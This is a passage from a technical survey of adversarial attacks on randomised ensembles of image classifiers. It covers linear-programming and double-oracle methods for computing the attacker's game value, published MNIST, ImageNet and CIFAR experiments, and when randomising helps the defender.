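The left side is the loss that the attack found so far is guaranteed to cause against every member. The right side is the smallest best-response loss over all rounds so far, and a defender could limit the loss to this value by using the weights from that round. In the three-member run, both sides equal 1/2 after two rounds, so λ is exactly 1/2. The general theorem only bounds the error by 1.6, which is uninformative because λ can't exceed 1.

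This gap is the number to report. Without it, calling an attack "optimal after 30 rounds" is uninformative, because the worst-case theorem is consistent with anything from a perfect answer to a nearly useless one.

Taking the best round also gives a tighter upper bound than Perdomo and Singer's method of averaging the weights over all the rounds. In the example, the average weights are (7/24, 7/24, 5/12), and A causes a loss of 7/12 against them.

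The attacker can also improve the lower bound. The procedure gives all T attacks equal probability, but he can instead choose the probabilities by solving the linear programme from the earlier section using only the loss patterns he has found. In the version of the run where ties go to A, this raises the guarantee after three rounds from 1/3 to 1/2 without any further search.

Many inputs need only one round, because λ is 1 if the best response to equal weights fools every member and 0 if it fools none.

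### Solving the linear programme instead

An ensemble with five members has at most 31 non-empty loss patterns. An evaluator who can test which of them are achievable can compute λ exactly by solving the linear programme once, without choosing β or introducing an error term.

When the ensemble's members are linear, listing all the candidate perturbations takes little more computation than finding one best response. The exact search finds the same perturbations whatever the member weights, so one full pass produces all the perturbations used in later rounds. That pass already determines the best randomised attack, which multiplicative weights only approximates.

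When a full list is too expensive, the evaluator can add attacks one at a time. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed this method for a robot that has to cross a building without being seen by hidden sensors. Applied to an ensemble, it works as follows:

1. Start with equal weights and an empty list of attacks.
2. Find the best response to the current weights and add it to the list.
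3. Solve the linear programme for the attacks on the list, which gives the best mixture of them and the best weights against them.
4. Return to step 2 with the new weights, and stop when the best response does no better than the mixture.

In the three-member example, the first best response is A. Against A alone, the defender puts all the weight on member 3, and the best response to that is B. With both A and B on the list, the linear programme gives a value of 1/2. A third search finds no attack that causes a loss above 1/2 against the new weights, so the answer is exact.

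McMahan and colleagues call this the *single oracle* algorithm, where an oracle is any routine that returns best responses. Their *double oracle* algorithm also starts the defender with a short list of options and adds the defender's best response in each round. This helps when both sides have a huge number of choices. With an ensemble of only five members, there is little reason not to include them all from the start.

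Both algorithms bound the value from above and below in each round, and the evaluator can stop as soon as the gap is small enough. In McMahan and colleagues' slowest comparison, the direct linear programme took 8,713 seconds and the double oracle algorithm took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds. (The direct programme had to represent the whole map, and the computer was short of memory, so the ratio won't carry over to ensembles.)

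Adding attacks in this way always terminates for a finite ensemble. A best response whose loss pattern is already on the list can't improve on the mixture, so every round either adds a new pattern or ends the run. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) extends the convergence result to games with infinitely many strategies when the payoff is continuous. The 0-1 loss isn't continuous, but the extension isn't needed here because there are finitely many loss patterns.

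The drawback of the double oracle algorithm is that it can take many rounds. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players each name a number from a fixed range. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the highest number, but the best reply to a list of small numbers is at most one more than the largest of them, so the algorithm climbs the whole range one number at a time. The paper then shows that the range, and therefore the number of rounds, can be exponential in the length of the game's description.

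With five members there are at most 31 patterns, so convergence cannot be that slow. With twenty members there are about a million patterns, and multiplicative weights has the better theoretical guarantee. However, Zhang and Sandholm also report that double oracle usually converges within tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even in games far too large to list. Both methods produce valid bounds as they run, so an evaluator can try the linear programme first, and the only risk is lost time.

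A linear programme over a fixed list of attacks finds only the best mixture of those attacks. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) builds a finite game from well-known attacks and defences and solves it exactly. The solution is an equilibrium among the listed attacks, but one new attack outside the list can raise the game's value. Steps 2 and 4 above search for such an attack.

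### When the best response is only approximate

All these guarantees assume an exact best response, which nobody can compute for neural networks of realistic size. Dropping this assumption affects the two bounds on λ very differently.

The lower bound still holds, because it is based on how often the recorded attacks fool each member, which anyone can check by running the members on the altered inputs. The upper bound is no longer guaranteed, because M_t is now only the loss that the search found. A better search might find a larger loss against the same weights, so the smallest M_t may lie below λ.

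If the search is not exact, the two supposed bounds can even agree on a wrong value. Suppose the evaluator of the three-member example replaces the exact search with ARC, the attack from *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, keeps β = 1/2, and takes members of equal weight in numerical order. ARC never finds A. It fools only member 3 in round 1, only member 2 in round 2 and only member 1 in round 3, after which the weights are equal again. The resulting attack fools each member with probability 1/3, and the smallest M_t is also 1/3, so the supposed bounds agree exactly even though the true value is 1/2.

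A search with a known error would be less of a problem. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) prove in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* that an approximate oracle gives an approximate solution to the whole game. For an attack, this means that if every search finds at least a fraction α of the highest possible expected loss, the randomised attack guarantees αλ minus the usual error term. If every search comes within a fixed amount of the highest loss, the guarantee falls by that amount instead. For neural networks, though, the evaluator doesn't know α and can't learn it from the run.

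Playing the game with a substitute for the 0-1 loss can also give the attacker a high payoff for a member it hasn't fooled. In Perdomo and Singer's substitute for neural networks, the payoff is 1 when the member is wrong and 2/(1 + eᶻ) when it is right, where z is the right label's score minus the highest wrong score. An attack that leaves a member right by a margin of 0.1 therefore has a payoff of 0.95.

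The substitute also distorts the weights. Step 3 now multiplies each weight by (1 − β) raised to the power of the payoff, so a member that an attack narrowly fails to fool loses nearly as much weight as one that it fools. Later rounds then give less priority to a member that no attack has fooled yet.

In the three-member example, with z equal to the distance from the boundary, the guarantees compare as follows:

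| Attack | Guarantee under the substitute | Guarantee under the 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single perturbation (−0.1, 0) | 0.62 | 0 |
| A or B, each with probability 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Both are the best attacks of their kind in the substitute game. Randomising appears to gain only 0.05 there, but the true gain is 0.5. An evaluator who has to search with a substitute should still score every recorded attack with the 0-1 loss, then solve the linear programme with those scores to get the final probabilities.

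### Perdomo and Singer's experiments

In 2019, Perdomo and Singer tested multiplicative weights on their two MNIST ensembles of linear classifiers, one for the digits 0 and 1 and the other for 0, 1 and 2. They also tested it on their five ImageNet networks (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG13, VGG19 and DenseNet161). Each test used 100 images.

The single attack in the table comes from the first round of the procedure, which finds the best response to equal weights. The randomised attack is the result of all 30 rounds.

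| Test | Best responses | Best member, single attack | Best member, randomised attack | Mean, single attack | Mean, randomised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three digits | exact | 30% | 16.8% | 12% | 13.4% |
| MNIST, two digits | exact | 34% | 15% | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| ImageNet | approximate | 36% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 15.12% |

The "best member" columns, which Perdomo and Singer label "Max", pick the best member separately for each image before averaging, so they don't give the accuracy of the ensemble's most robust classifier. If only member 1 classifies one image correctly under attack and only member 2 classifies another correctly, the score over the two images is 100%, although each member's accuracy is 50%. The score suits a defender who may pick a different member for each image after learning the attack distribution, and it is at least as high as the accuracy of any fixed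 member.

On both MNIST tasks, randomising the attack slightly raised the classifiers' mean accuracy, because the later attacks are best responses to unequal weights and target the classifiers that earlier attacks missed.

The gain from randomising can also be measured as extra perturbation budget. On the three-digit task, the best response to equal weights needed an ℓ2 budget of 1.57, about 20% more than the randomised attack's 1.3, to reduce the best-member accuracy to the same level.

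### Which gaps are exact

On MNIST, the best single attack's 30% is exact for those 100 images, but the 16.8% comes from the mixture that 30 rounds produced, and a better mixture may exist. The fall from the first round to the last may therefore differ from the exact gap between the best single attack and the best randomised one, although Perdomo and Singer describe them as the same.

The reported results limit how much better the optimal attack could be. On every image, λ can't exceed the expected loss of the best response to equal weights, so the optimal best-member accuracy can't be below the 12% mean accuracy under that attack. It therefore lies between 12% and 16.8% on the three-digit task, and between 12.8% and 15% on the two-digit task. Averaged over the images, the attack after 30 rounds was within 4.8 percentage points of the optimum on three digits and 2.2 on two, closer than the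 46 points in the theorem. The gain from optimal randomising is 13.2 to 18 points on three digits and 19 to 21.2 on two.

These ranges apply only to the chosen images. An accuracy of 30% on a sample of 100 images estimates the accuracy on similar images with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

The ImageNet figures don't support such a range, because the approximate search (40 steps of PGD on the substitute loss) missed better single attacks on some images. The randomised attack did hold the best-member accuracy to 24.2%, but the optimum could be much lower. On the three-digit task, the randomised attack built from PGD searches left a best-member accuracy of 52%, while a single attack from one exact search, with no randomising, left 30%.

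The fall from 36% to 24.2% also has two possible causes, randomising and longer searching. The randomised attack used 30 searches per image and the single attack used one, so a later search may have found a common perturbation that the first one missed. On such an image the improvement comes from searching longer, and always using that perturbation would do better than mixing it with others. A fair comparison would set the mixture against the best single attack from all 30 rounds, judged by how many members it fools. Perdomo and Singer's baselines don't include that attack, so the 11.8-point gap can't be credited to randomising alone.

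### Why attacking the averaged model did worse

The attack on the averaged model did much worse than the randomised attack in all three tests, with a best-member accuracy of 55% on three digits, 65% on two digits and 55% on ImageNet. On the three-digit task, it needed a budget of 2.1 to match the randomised attack, 62% more than the randomised attack's budget.

A weak search can't explain the result on MNIST, because an average of linear classifiers is linear and the strongest attack on it is known exactly. The attack optimally targeted the average classifier, which was the wrong objective.

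The averaged classifier fails when the fooled members' scores outweigh the others'. For example, if two members are wrong by a score of 3 each and three are right by a score of 1 each, the total favours the wrong label by 3, even though most members are right and a member drawn uniformly at random is wrong only 40% of the time. Such failures are more likely with Perdomo and Singer's MNIST members because they rely on mostly different pixels.

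They looked for a similar effect in the ImageNet networks using *saliency maps*, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output. Some regions that were central for individual networks were less prominent in the averaged model's map. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it.

The ImageNet comparison was also uneven. The attack on the averaged model was a momentum method that had won a competition in 2017, run with settings close to its original five steps. The randomised attack used 30 rounds of 40 steps on five networks, or 6,000 gradient computations per image, compared with about 25 for the baseline at five steps. The single attack from one round, which used 200 gradients, reduced the best-member accuracy from 55% to 36%, but it still used eight times as much computation as the baseline.

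### Later work

No one appears to have replicated these experiments or run a larger test with newer networks. Most research on attacking several models still looks for a single perturbation. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of attacks meant to fool unseen models, describes newer methods that adjust how much weight each model gets during the search. AdaEA does this to reduce conflicts between the models' gradients, and SMER sets the weights by reinforcement learning.

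*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) works with distributions over perturbations, and a footnote lists randomised attackers among the important alternatives to deterministic ones. Its method learns a distribution that gives a cautious estimate of how often a model withstands random perturbations. This estimate differs from λ because no defender responds by choosing a member of the ensemble. The main published measurement of the gain from randomising against an ensemble of neural networks is still the one from 2019, which used 100 images and a search known to have missed stronger attacks.

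## From one input to a whole data set

The game value λ is defined for a single input. In practice, an ensemble uses one set of member weights for all inputs, and evaluators usually report its expected loss over a data set. Averaging the per-input values can greatly understate this loss, because the average assumes that the defender can change her weights for every input.

### Why the per-input values understate the risk

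Suppose an ensemble has two members and the data set has two inputs. The attacker can fool only member 1 on the first input and only member 2 on the second. Each input on its own has a value of 0, because the defender can put all the weight on the member the attacker can't fool. But a defender who uses the same weights p for both inputs loses p₁ on the first and p₂ on the second, which averages 1/2 whatever the weights.

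Let λ_j be the value of input j, and M_j(p, v) the expected loss on input j when the attacker uses v against weights p. For N inputs, define

$$R(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_v M_j(p,v), \qquad \Lambda = \min_p R(p).$$

Then, for every choice of p,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lambda_j \;\le\; \Lambda \;\le\; R(p).$$

The first inequality holds because no shared set of weights can do better on an input than the weights chosen for that input alone. The second holds because Λ is the minimum of R. By the minimax theorem, Λ is also the average loss that the attacker can guarantee against a defender who picks one member for the whole data set after seeing the attacker's distributions.

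All three figures differ if there are three inputs, two of them vulnerable only under member 1 and one only under member 2:

| Question | Figure | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| What would the ensemble lose if its owner could reset the weights for each input? | average of λ_j | 0 |
| What is the least it can lose with one set of weights? | Λ | 1/3, by always using member 2 |
| What does it lose with the weights it has? | R(p) | 1/2 for equal weights |

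Resetting the weights for each input can require knowledge that no defender has. Suppose one member labels every photograph "cat" and the other labels every photograph "dog". For any photograph of a cat or a dog, one member is right whatever the attacker does, so every λ_j is 0. To achieve that loss, the defender would already have to know the correct label. If the data set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, any fixed weights give an average loss of 1/2.

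With n members, the average of the λ_j can fall short of Λ by as much as (n − 1)/n. The gap is this large when there are n inputs, one perturbation of each input fools every member but one, and a different member resists on each input. The gap can't be larger. With equal weights, the loss is at most (n − 1)/n on any input without a common perturbation, and an input with a common perturbation has λ_j = 1, so it adds nothing to the gap.

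In Perdomo and Singer's MNIST tests, the gap was small. The optimal best-member accuracy is a per-input figure, so the limits already given for it apply to the average of the λ_j, which lies between 0.832 and 0.88 on three digits and between 0.85 and 0.872 on two. Λ lies in the same ranges, because each upper limit is R(p) for equal weights. On ImageNet, only the lower limit of 0.758 is valid, because the search was approximate.

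### Over many inputs, the attacker rarely needs to randomise

A defender who must use the same weights everywhere also makes the attacker's task easier. He can fool member 1 on some inputs and member 2 on others, which has much the same effect as flipping a coin on each. The linear programme for one input extends to N inputs and shows how much randomising remains necessary. Let q_{j,S} be the probability that he uses an attack with loss pattern S on input j:

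$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximise } \; & t \\ \text{subject to } \; & \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{S \ni i} q_{j,S} \ge t \quad \text{for every member } i, \\ & \sum_S q_{j,S} = 1 \quad \text{for every input } j, \qquad q_{j,S} \ge 0. \end{aligned}$$

The largest possible t is Λ, and some optimal attack randomises on at most n − 1 of the N inputs.

The proof works by counting non-zero variables. The programme has n + N constraints so, as with a single input, some optimal solution has at most n + N non-zero variables. If Λ is above 0, t is one of them, so at most N + n − 1 probabilities are non-zero. Each of the N inputs has at least one non-zero probability, because its probabilities add up to 1, and each input on which the attacker randomises has at least two. In this solution, the attacker therefore randomises on at most n − 1 inputs. If Λ is 0, every attack is optimal, including those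 that never randomise.

The attacker can also give up randomising altogether. On each of the n − 1 inputs, he keeps one attack from the mixture and drops the rest. This lowers a member's average loss by at most 1/N per input, so a fixed assignment of attacks to inputs guarantees at least

$$\Lambda - \frac{n-1}{N}.$$

Suppose a data set has 101 inputs and, as in the three-member example, attack A fools members 1 and 2 on every input while attack B fools only member 3. The attacker can use A on 50 inputs, B on another 50, and flip a coin to choose between them on the last, so each member is wrong half the time on average. If he always uses A on the last input instead, member 3 is wrong on only 50 of the 101 inputs, and the error rate he can guarantee falls from 0.5 to about 0.495.

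With a five-member ensemble, randomising adds at most 4 percentage points to the attacker's guarantee on 100 images, and at most 0.04 points on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Perdomo and Singer's gain of 13.2 points on 100 images was possible only because their score lets the defender pick a different member for each image.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The defender has a finite list of members. If she can choose from infinitely many classifiers, n − 1 is no limit at all.
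- She can't choose by input. If she can, each input is a separate game, and the attacker may need to randomise on all of them.
- Every input counts equally. Otherwise the possible loss is the sum of the n − 1 largest shares, and an attacker who keeps submitting one input is back to N = 1.
- The attacker knows the data set well enough to balance his attacks across it. If he doesn't know which inputs will arrive, he may still prefer to randomise on each.

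### Attacks that can split a point

Meunier and colleagues study the game for a whole data distribution and a possibly infinite family of classifiers. They describe an attack as a *coupling*, a joint distribution over original inputs and their altered versions. The originals must follow the data distribution, and each altered version must keep its label and stay within ε of its original. A coupling can split the probability at one original input among several altered versions, whereas the usual attack is a map that sends each original to exactly one.

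They need couplings because minimax theorems require a convex set of strategies. Choosing at random between two couplings gives another coupling, which is generally not true of maps. They also prove that the set of couplings is compact, which ensures that a strongest attack exists. Their transport cost is zero for moves up to a distance of ε and infinite for longer ones, so the tools for Wasserstein distances apply while the limit still holds for every input, not just on average.

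Their line example shows why splitting matters. Half of the data is at 0, and the rest is divided between −1 and 1. With no attack, f₁ and f₂ each have a loss of 1/4. In every row below, the attacker moves the points at −1 and 1 to 0, where both classifiers misclassify them.

| Where the attacker moves the point at 0 | Loss of f₁ | Loss of f₂ | Loss of an equal draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| To −1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
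| To 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| To −1 or 1, with equal probability | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

In the last row neither side can gain by changing its plan when the defender draws with equal weights, so the value is 3/4.

The attacker has to randomise because half of the data sits at a single point, and a map must move all of it to the same place. If that half were split evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, he could move one group left and the other right, and each classifier would have a loss of 3/4 without randomising. More generally, if the ensemble is finite and the data distribution has no point masses, Lyapunov's convexity theorem implies that some map does as well as the best coupling. A data set of N inputs falls between these two cases, with a point mass of 1/N at each input.

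### When an exact equilibrium exists

Meunier and colleagues use Fan's minimax theorem to derive their minimax equality, called *strong duality*, for infinite families of classifiers. Fan's theorem generalises von Neumann's and requires only one of the two strategy sets to be compact, a condition that the set of couplings meets.

The attacker always has an optimal strategy, so an exact equilibrium exists whenever some mixture of classifiers attains the value of the game. Meunier and colleagues show that this happens if the set of classifier parameters is compact and the loss is lower semi-continuous in those parameters, meaning that it can't jump upwards in the limit. The 0-1 loss can fail to be lower semi-continuous when an input on the decision boundary counts as an error. Each classifier in a sequence may label an input correctly while the limiting classifier has that input exactly on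 its boundary, so the loss jumps from 0 to 1.

A finite ensemble always has an exact equilibrium, because R(p) is a continuous function of n weights and therefore has a minimum.

### Learning weights over a data set

If an evaluator knows the achievable loss patterns, the linear programme for N inputs also gives the best weights. Nobody knows these patterns for neural networks, so the available methods alternate between attacking the data set and adjusting the weights.

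Meunier and colleagues start with a subgradient method, which works because R(p) is convex:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Find the best response to the current weights on every input.
3. Compute each member's average loss under those attacks, and subtract a small multiple of it from the member's weight.
4. Replace the result with the nearest valid set of weights, and return to step 2.

In the three-input example above, member 1 has an average loss of 2/3 and member 2 has an average loss of 1/3 in every round, so weight moves from member 1 to member 2 until member 2 has all of it.

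Under the 0-1 loss, the best weights found in T rounds have a risk within 2δ + 2√(n/T) of Λ, where δ is the error of the search. With an exact search, this bound guarantees a risk within 0.1 of Λ after 2,000 rounds for five members and 8,000 for twenty. Multiplicative weights also works on a data set if each update uses the members' average losses, and its bound gives the same guarantee after only 644 and 1,199 rounds. The condition on δ is hard to meet, because every member's average loss must be within δ of its loss under a true best response, and attack programs for neural networks don't guarantee this.

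Their second method replaces the maximum over attacks on input j with a smooth function of the weights:

$$\alpha \ln\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \exp\frac{M_j(p,u_k)}{\alpha}\right),$$

where u₁, …, u_m are random points in the ball of allowed perturbations. The formula comes from charging the attacker for concentrating his attack instead of spreading it evenly over the ball. The charge makes him randomise on every input, even where a single attack would be best. The smoothed problem is easier to solve, with an optimisation error that falls like 1/T².

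The smoothed value never exceeds the true worst case, but it can be far below it. Suppose a single member errs on one-millionth of the ball and nowhere else, so the true worst-case loss is 1. Even with unlimited sampling, the formula gives only 0.002 at α = 0.1, though it gives 0.986 at α = 0.001. However, 1,000 random points have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting that region. Meunier and colleagues' bound on the sampling error also contains a factor of e^(1/α), about 10⁴³⁴ at α = 0.001. They used α = 0.001 on images and replaced the random points with five short runs of PGD.

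Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, train the members and their weights together. Their method, FRAT, gives each input its own attack distribution but uses the same mixture of members for all inputs. In each round, it draws altered inputs using PGD with added random noise, trains every member on them, and multiplies each member's weight by a factor that shrinks as that member's loss grows.

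An idealised version of FRAT provably approaches an equilibrium at a rate of roughly 1/T, where T is the length of the run. This version runs in continuous time, with infinitely many members whose starting parameters cover every possible setting, and it needs a smooth loss, which rules out the 0-1 loss. The rate also requires the members' learning speed to shrink like 1/T², so no member's parameters move further than a constant divided by T over the run. Almost all the progress in the proof therefore comes from reweighting members that were good from the start. The practical version, however, has only two to four networks, which have to learn nearly everything by changing their parameters.

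### What the experiments measured

Meunier and colleagues first tested their methods on 1,000 points in the plane, using ten linear classifiers. They approximated the attacker's best response by trying 1,000 random perturbations per point. The best mixture had a lower risk than the best single classifier at every budget above 2.

Xie and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 training points and 20 linear classifiers. The two methods that only adjust weights did much worse than those that also train the members, because good weights can't make up for a poor list of members. Results for the weight-only methods also varied widely from run to run.

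For CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues extended their method to train up to four ResNet-18 networks together with their mixture weights. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they report that every mixture beat a single adversarially trained network by more than one percentage point. They kept the better of two runs for each set-up. Training a mixture of two networks took about four times as long as training a single network, and a mixture of four took about twelve times as long.

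Xie and colleagues later compared this method with FRAT and with Pinot and colleagues' two-member method. They attacked each image with two versions of AutoPGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. The table gives accuracy under the stronger attack on each image.

| Training method | Members | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1 | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| Pinot and colleagues' method | 2 | 45.0% | 22.5% |
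| Meunier and colleagues' method | 2 | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| Meunier and colleagues' method | 4 | 47.3% | 24.2% |
| FRAT | 2 | 48.5% | 23.9% |
| FRAT | 4 | 49.4% | 25.5% |

Meunier and colleagues reported an advantage for their mixtures on CIFAR-10, but in this comparison the mixtures scored slightly below the single network. FRAT with four members beat the single network by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100.

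Even these margins are doubtful. Both groups attacked the mixtures through the members' average loss, which later work found weak because it tries to fool every member at once. A single network's average loss is its own loss, so the weakness affects only the mixtures and biases the comparison in favour of randomising. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* reported that the comparison reversed for Pinot and colleagues' method. On equal-weight ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag later found that ARC-R, a revised ARC, was stronger than ARC and adapted versions of PGD and two other standard attacks. Retesting the mixtures in the table with ARC-R or the lattice climber could remove a lead of two points.

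The results also call for caution because measured robustness depends on the attack. Pinot and colleagues' method kept 53.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack used cross-entropy, the highest figure in the comparison, but 45.2% when it used a loss based on differences between the scores. In a further test by Meunier and colleagues, a five-member mixture appeared most robust after 198 rounds of training under a 20-step attack. Under a 100-step attack, its accuracy was 45.3% after 198 rounds, lower than the 47.6% it had after 101.

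### Losses that no classifier can avoid

Λ depends on which classifiers are in the defender's ensemble. Another calculation gives the loss that no classifier, randomised or not, could avoid on the same data. The attacker causes this loss by moving inputs with different labels to the same point, where no classifier can tell them apart.

For the 0-1 loss, the calculation is another linear programme. Its variables are the probabilities g_j that input j receives the right label under attack. If the attacker can move a group of inputs with different labels to one point, their probabilities can add up to at most 1. The lowest worst-case loss that any classifier can have is 1 minus the largest average g_j that these constraints allow. In the line example this bound is 1/2, and a classifier that always answers +1 achieves it.

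If inputs with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, the attacker can't move any two of them to the same point, and the bound is 0. Meunier and colleagues note that a nearest-neighbour classifier then has a loss of 0 under attack. Any loss an ensemble has on such data comes from its members and weights.

An attacker facing unrestricted classifiers may have to randomise on every input. Suppose three inputs with different labels form a triangle with sides of 1.9, and the ℓ2 budget is 1. The attacker can move any two inputs to their midpoint, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic map can therefore merge only one pair, for a loss of 1/3. If the attacker instead sends each input to one of its two midpoints with equal probability, each midpoint receives two labels equally often, and the loss is 1/2. The gap of 1/6 stays the same for a data set made of any number of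 such triangles, placed far apart. With a finite ensemble, the gap would shrink towards 0 as N grows.

The number of possible groups rises quickly with the number of labels. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* points out that leaving out the larger groups keeps the bound valid but may weaken it. In an example from Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, three inputs with different labels are at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker may change each input's coordinates by a total of 1. The attacker can move all three to the origin, which makes the bound 2/3. Using only pairs lowers it to 1/2.

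Kim and Kwon use the example to show that the bound can change abruptly. If the third input moves left at all, it can no longer meet either of the others, and the bound falls from 2/3 to 1/3. An evaluator should therefore compute such a bound at several budgets.

To avoid these jumps, they replace the hard budget with a penalty that grows smoothly with distance, such as (distance/ε)² per input. If each label's data also has a density on a connected region, the optimal attack is unique. When the penalty is smooth and the dual problem has a unique solution, the risk computed from N samples varies around its own average by an amount of order 1/√N. They prove that the dual solution is unique for most two-label cases. The average may differ from the true risk, and they obtain a similar result centred on the true risk only after adding noise to the data. Their general bound on the excess risk of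 a classifier fitted to N samples falls like N^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions. For CIFAR images, which have 3,072 dimensions, halving that bound would take 2³⁰⁷² times as much data, although the bound falls faster when the data is concentrated near a low-dimensional set. None of these statistical guarantees covers a hard budget.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness* extends the calculation to cross-entropy. With a finite data set, the problem is still convex and has finitely many variables. Cross-entropy is always at least 1 minus the probability given to the right label, so the older 0-1 bound already implies a cross-entropy of at least 0.5 in the line example. The exact minimum is ln 2, or about 0.693, which a classifier reaches by giving both labels a probability of 1/2 everywhere. A network whose cross-entropy under attack is close to such a minimum can gain little from further training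 on that loss, but this doesn't limit its error rate under stronger attacks.

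## Choosing member weights and deciding whether to randomise

The linear programme that computes the attacker's best guarantee also gives the defender's best weights. Deciding whether the defender should draw members at random is harder, because a deterministic rule may lose less under attack.

### Reading the weights off the programme

The attacker's programme has one constraint per member. Solving it also produces a *shadow price* for each constraint, which measures how fast the guarantee t would fall if he had to fool that member slightly more often. These prices add up to 1, and they are the best member weights. For one input, they solve

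$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimise } \; & s \\ \text{subject to } \; & \sum_{i \in S} p_i \le s \quad \text{for every achievable pattern } S, \\ & \sum_i p_i = 1, \qquad p_i \ge 0. \end{aligned}$$

With N inputs, each input j has its own s_j, and the defender minimises their average.

In the three-member example with a budget of 1, the constraints are p₁ + p₂ ≤ s and p₃ ≤ s, which give the weights found earlier, with half on member 3 and half on members 1 and 2 together. Equal weights raise the worst-case loss from 1/2 to 2/3.

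Equal weights reduced accuracy less in the real ensembles that Dbouk and Shanbhag tested. They took networks trained with MRBoost, a method for ensembles that average their scores, and drew one at random for each query. For five MobileNetV1 networks on CIFAR-10, the best weights they found were 1/4 on each of the first four and zero on the fifth. Dropping the fifth network raised accuracy under attack from 48.05% to 48.91%. For four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, tuning the weights raised it from 24.04% to 25.65%.

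### When the attacker has a different budget

Several sets of weights can perform equally well at the planned budget but very differently at another. The table gives the worst-case loss in the three-member example for five choices of (p₁, p₂, p₃).

| Weights | ε from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 0.922 | 0.922 to 1.082 | 1.082 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each budget | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
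| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

A defender who plans for a budget of 0.85 should use member 3 alone, but then loses everything if the attacker's budget reaches 0.9. The last three rows are all optimal at a budget of 1, but at 1.1 their losses are 1/2, 1 and 3/4. A solver returns only one optimal answer, not necessarily the one with the smallest loss at larger budgets.

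No single choice of weights is close to optimal at every budget. For budgets between 0.7 and 0.9, the loss is at least p₁, while the best possible loss is 0. For budgets above 1.082, the loss is at least 1 − p₁, while the best possible loss is 1/2. The two gaps add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. With weights (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), the loss is never more than 1/4 above the best possible.

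An owner who is unsure of the attacker's budget can minimise the average loss over several budgets. This is the same linear programme, with each combination of input and budget treated as a separate input.

### A theorem in favour of randomising

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proved that for any deterministic classifier h₁, some randomised classifier has a strictly better worst-case score. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

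- There are two labels, and data with either label can occur anywhere in the input space.
- The classifier h₁ is the sign of a continuous function.
- The attacker doesn't randomise. He may move each input by at most ε and pays a price κ, between 0 and 1, for each input he moves. His score is the expected loss minus κ times the share of inputs moved.
- The second classifier, h₂, is the defender's best response to an optimal attack on h₁.
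- The defender uses h₁ with a probability α that is below 1 but greater than both κ and 1 − κ.

A perturbation that fools only h₂ gains the attacker at most 1 − α, and the condition on α makes this less than the penalty for moving the input. Because of this penalty, adding h₂ gives the attacker no new inputs worth perturbing, while it protects some of the inputs on which h₁ alone would fail.

As κ approaches 0, the lower limit on α approaches 1 and no permissible mixture remains. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an attacker who faces no penalty for moving inputs within the budget, the kind that standard tests simulate. The mixture also depends on h₁, and the theorem doesn't quantify the improvement, so it doesn't show that one mixture beats every deterministic classifier.

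Pinot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a drawing of points on either side of a boundary, this time with no penalty on the attacker. The attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points and an adversarially trained one on seven. If the defender chooses with equal probability between the original classifier and a best response to the attack on it, the attacker succeeds on 6.5 points on average. The drawing compares only these options and does not show whether another deterministic classifier would do better still.

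### With two labels, a threshold can replace the draw

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, consider two labels and an attacker who faces no penalty. They show that for any randomised classifier, some deterministic classifier has a worst-case loss at least as low. If the randomised classifier is an ensemble, some weighted vote of its members achieves this.

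Let g(x) be the total weight of the members that label x as +1. This is also the probability of getting +1 from a single member drawn with probability equal to its weight. The ensemble can instead answer +1 whenever g(x) is greater than a fixed threshold τ between 0 and 1. Setting τ = 1/2 gives a weighted majority vote, and raising τ increases the weight needed for a +1 answer.

Some threshold must do at least as well as the draw. Suppose the defender picks τ uniformly at random, so the answer is still +1 with probability g(x). The attacker's best perturbation makes g as small as possible if the true label is +1, and as large as possible if it is −1. In both cases, it causes an error at every threshold where any perturbation could. The attacker therefore gains nothing by knowing τ before choosing a perturbation, so the loss of the random draw equals the average loss over all thresholds, and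 at least one threshold does no worse than that average.

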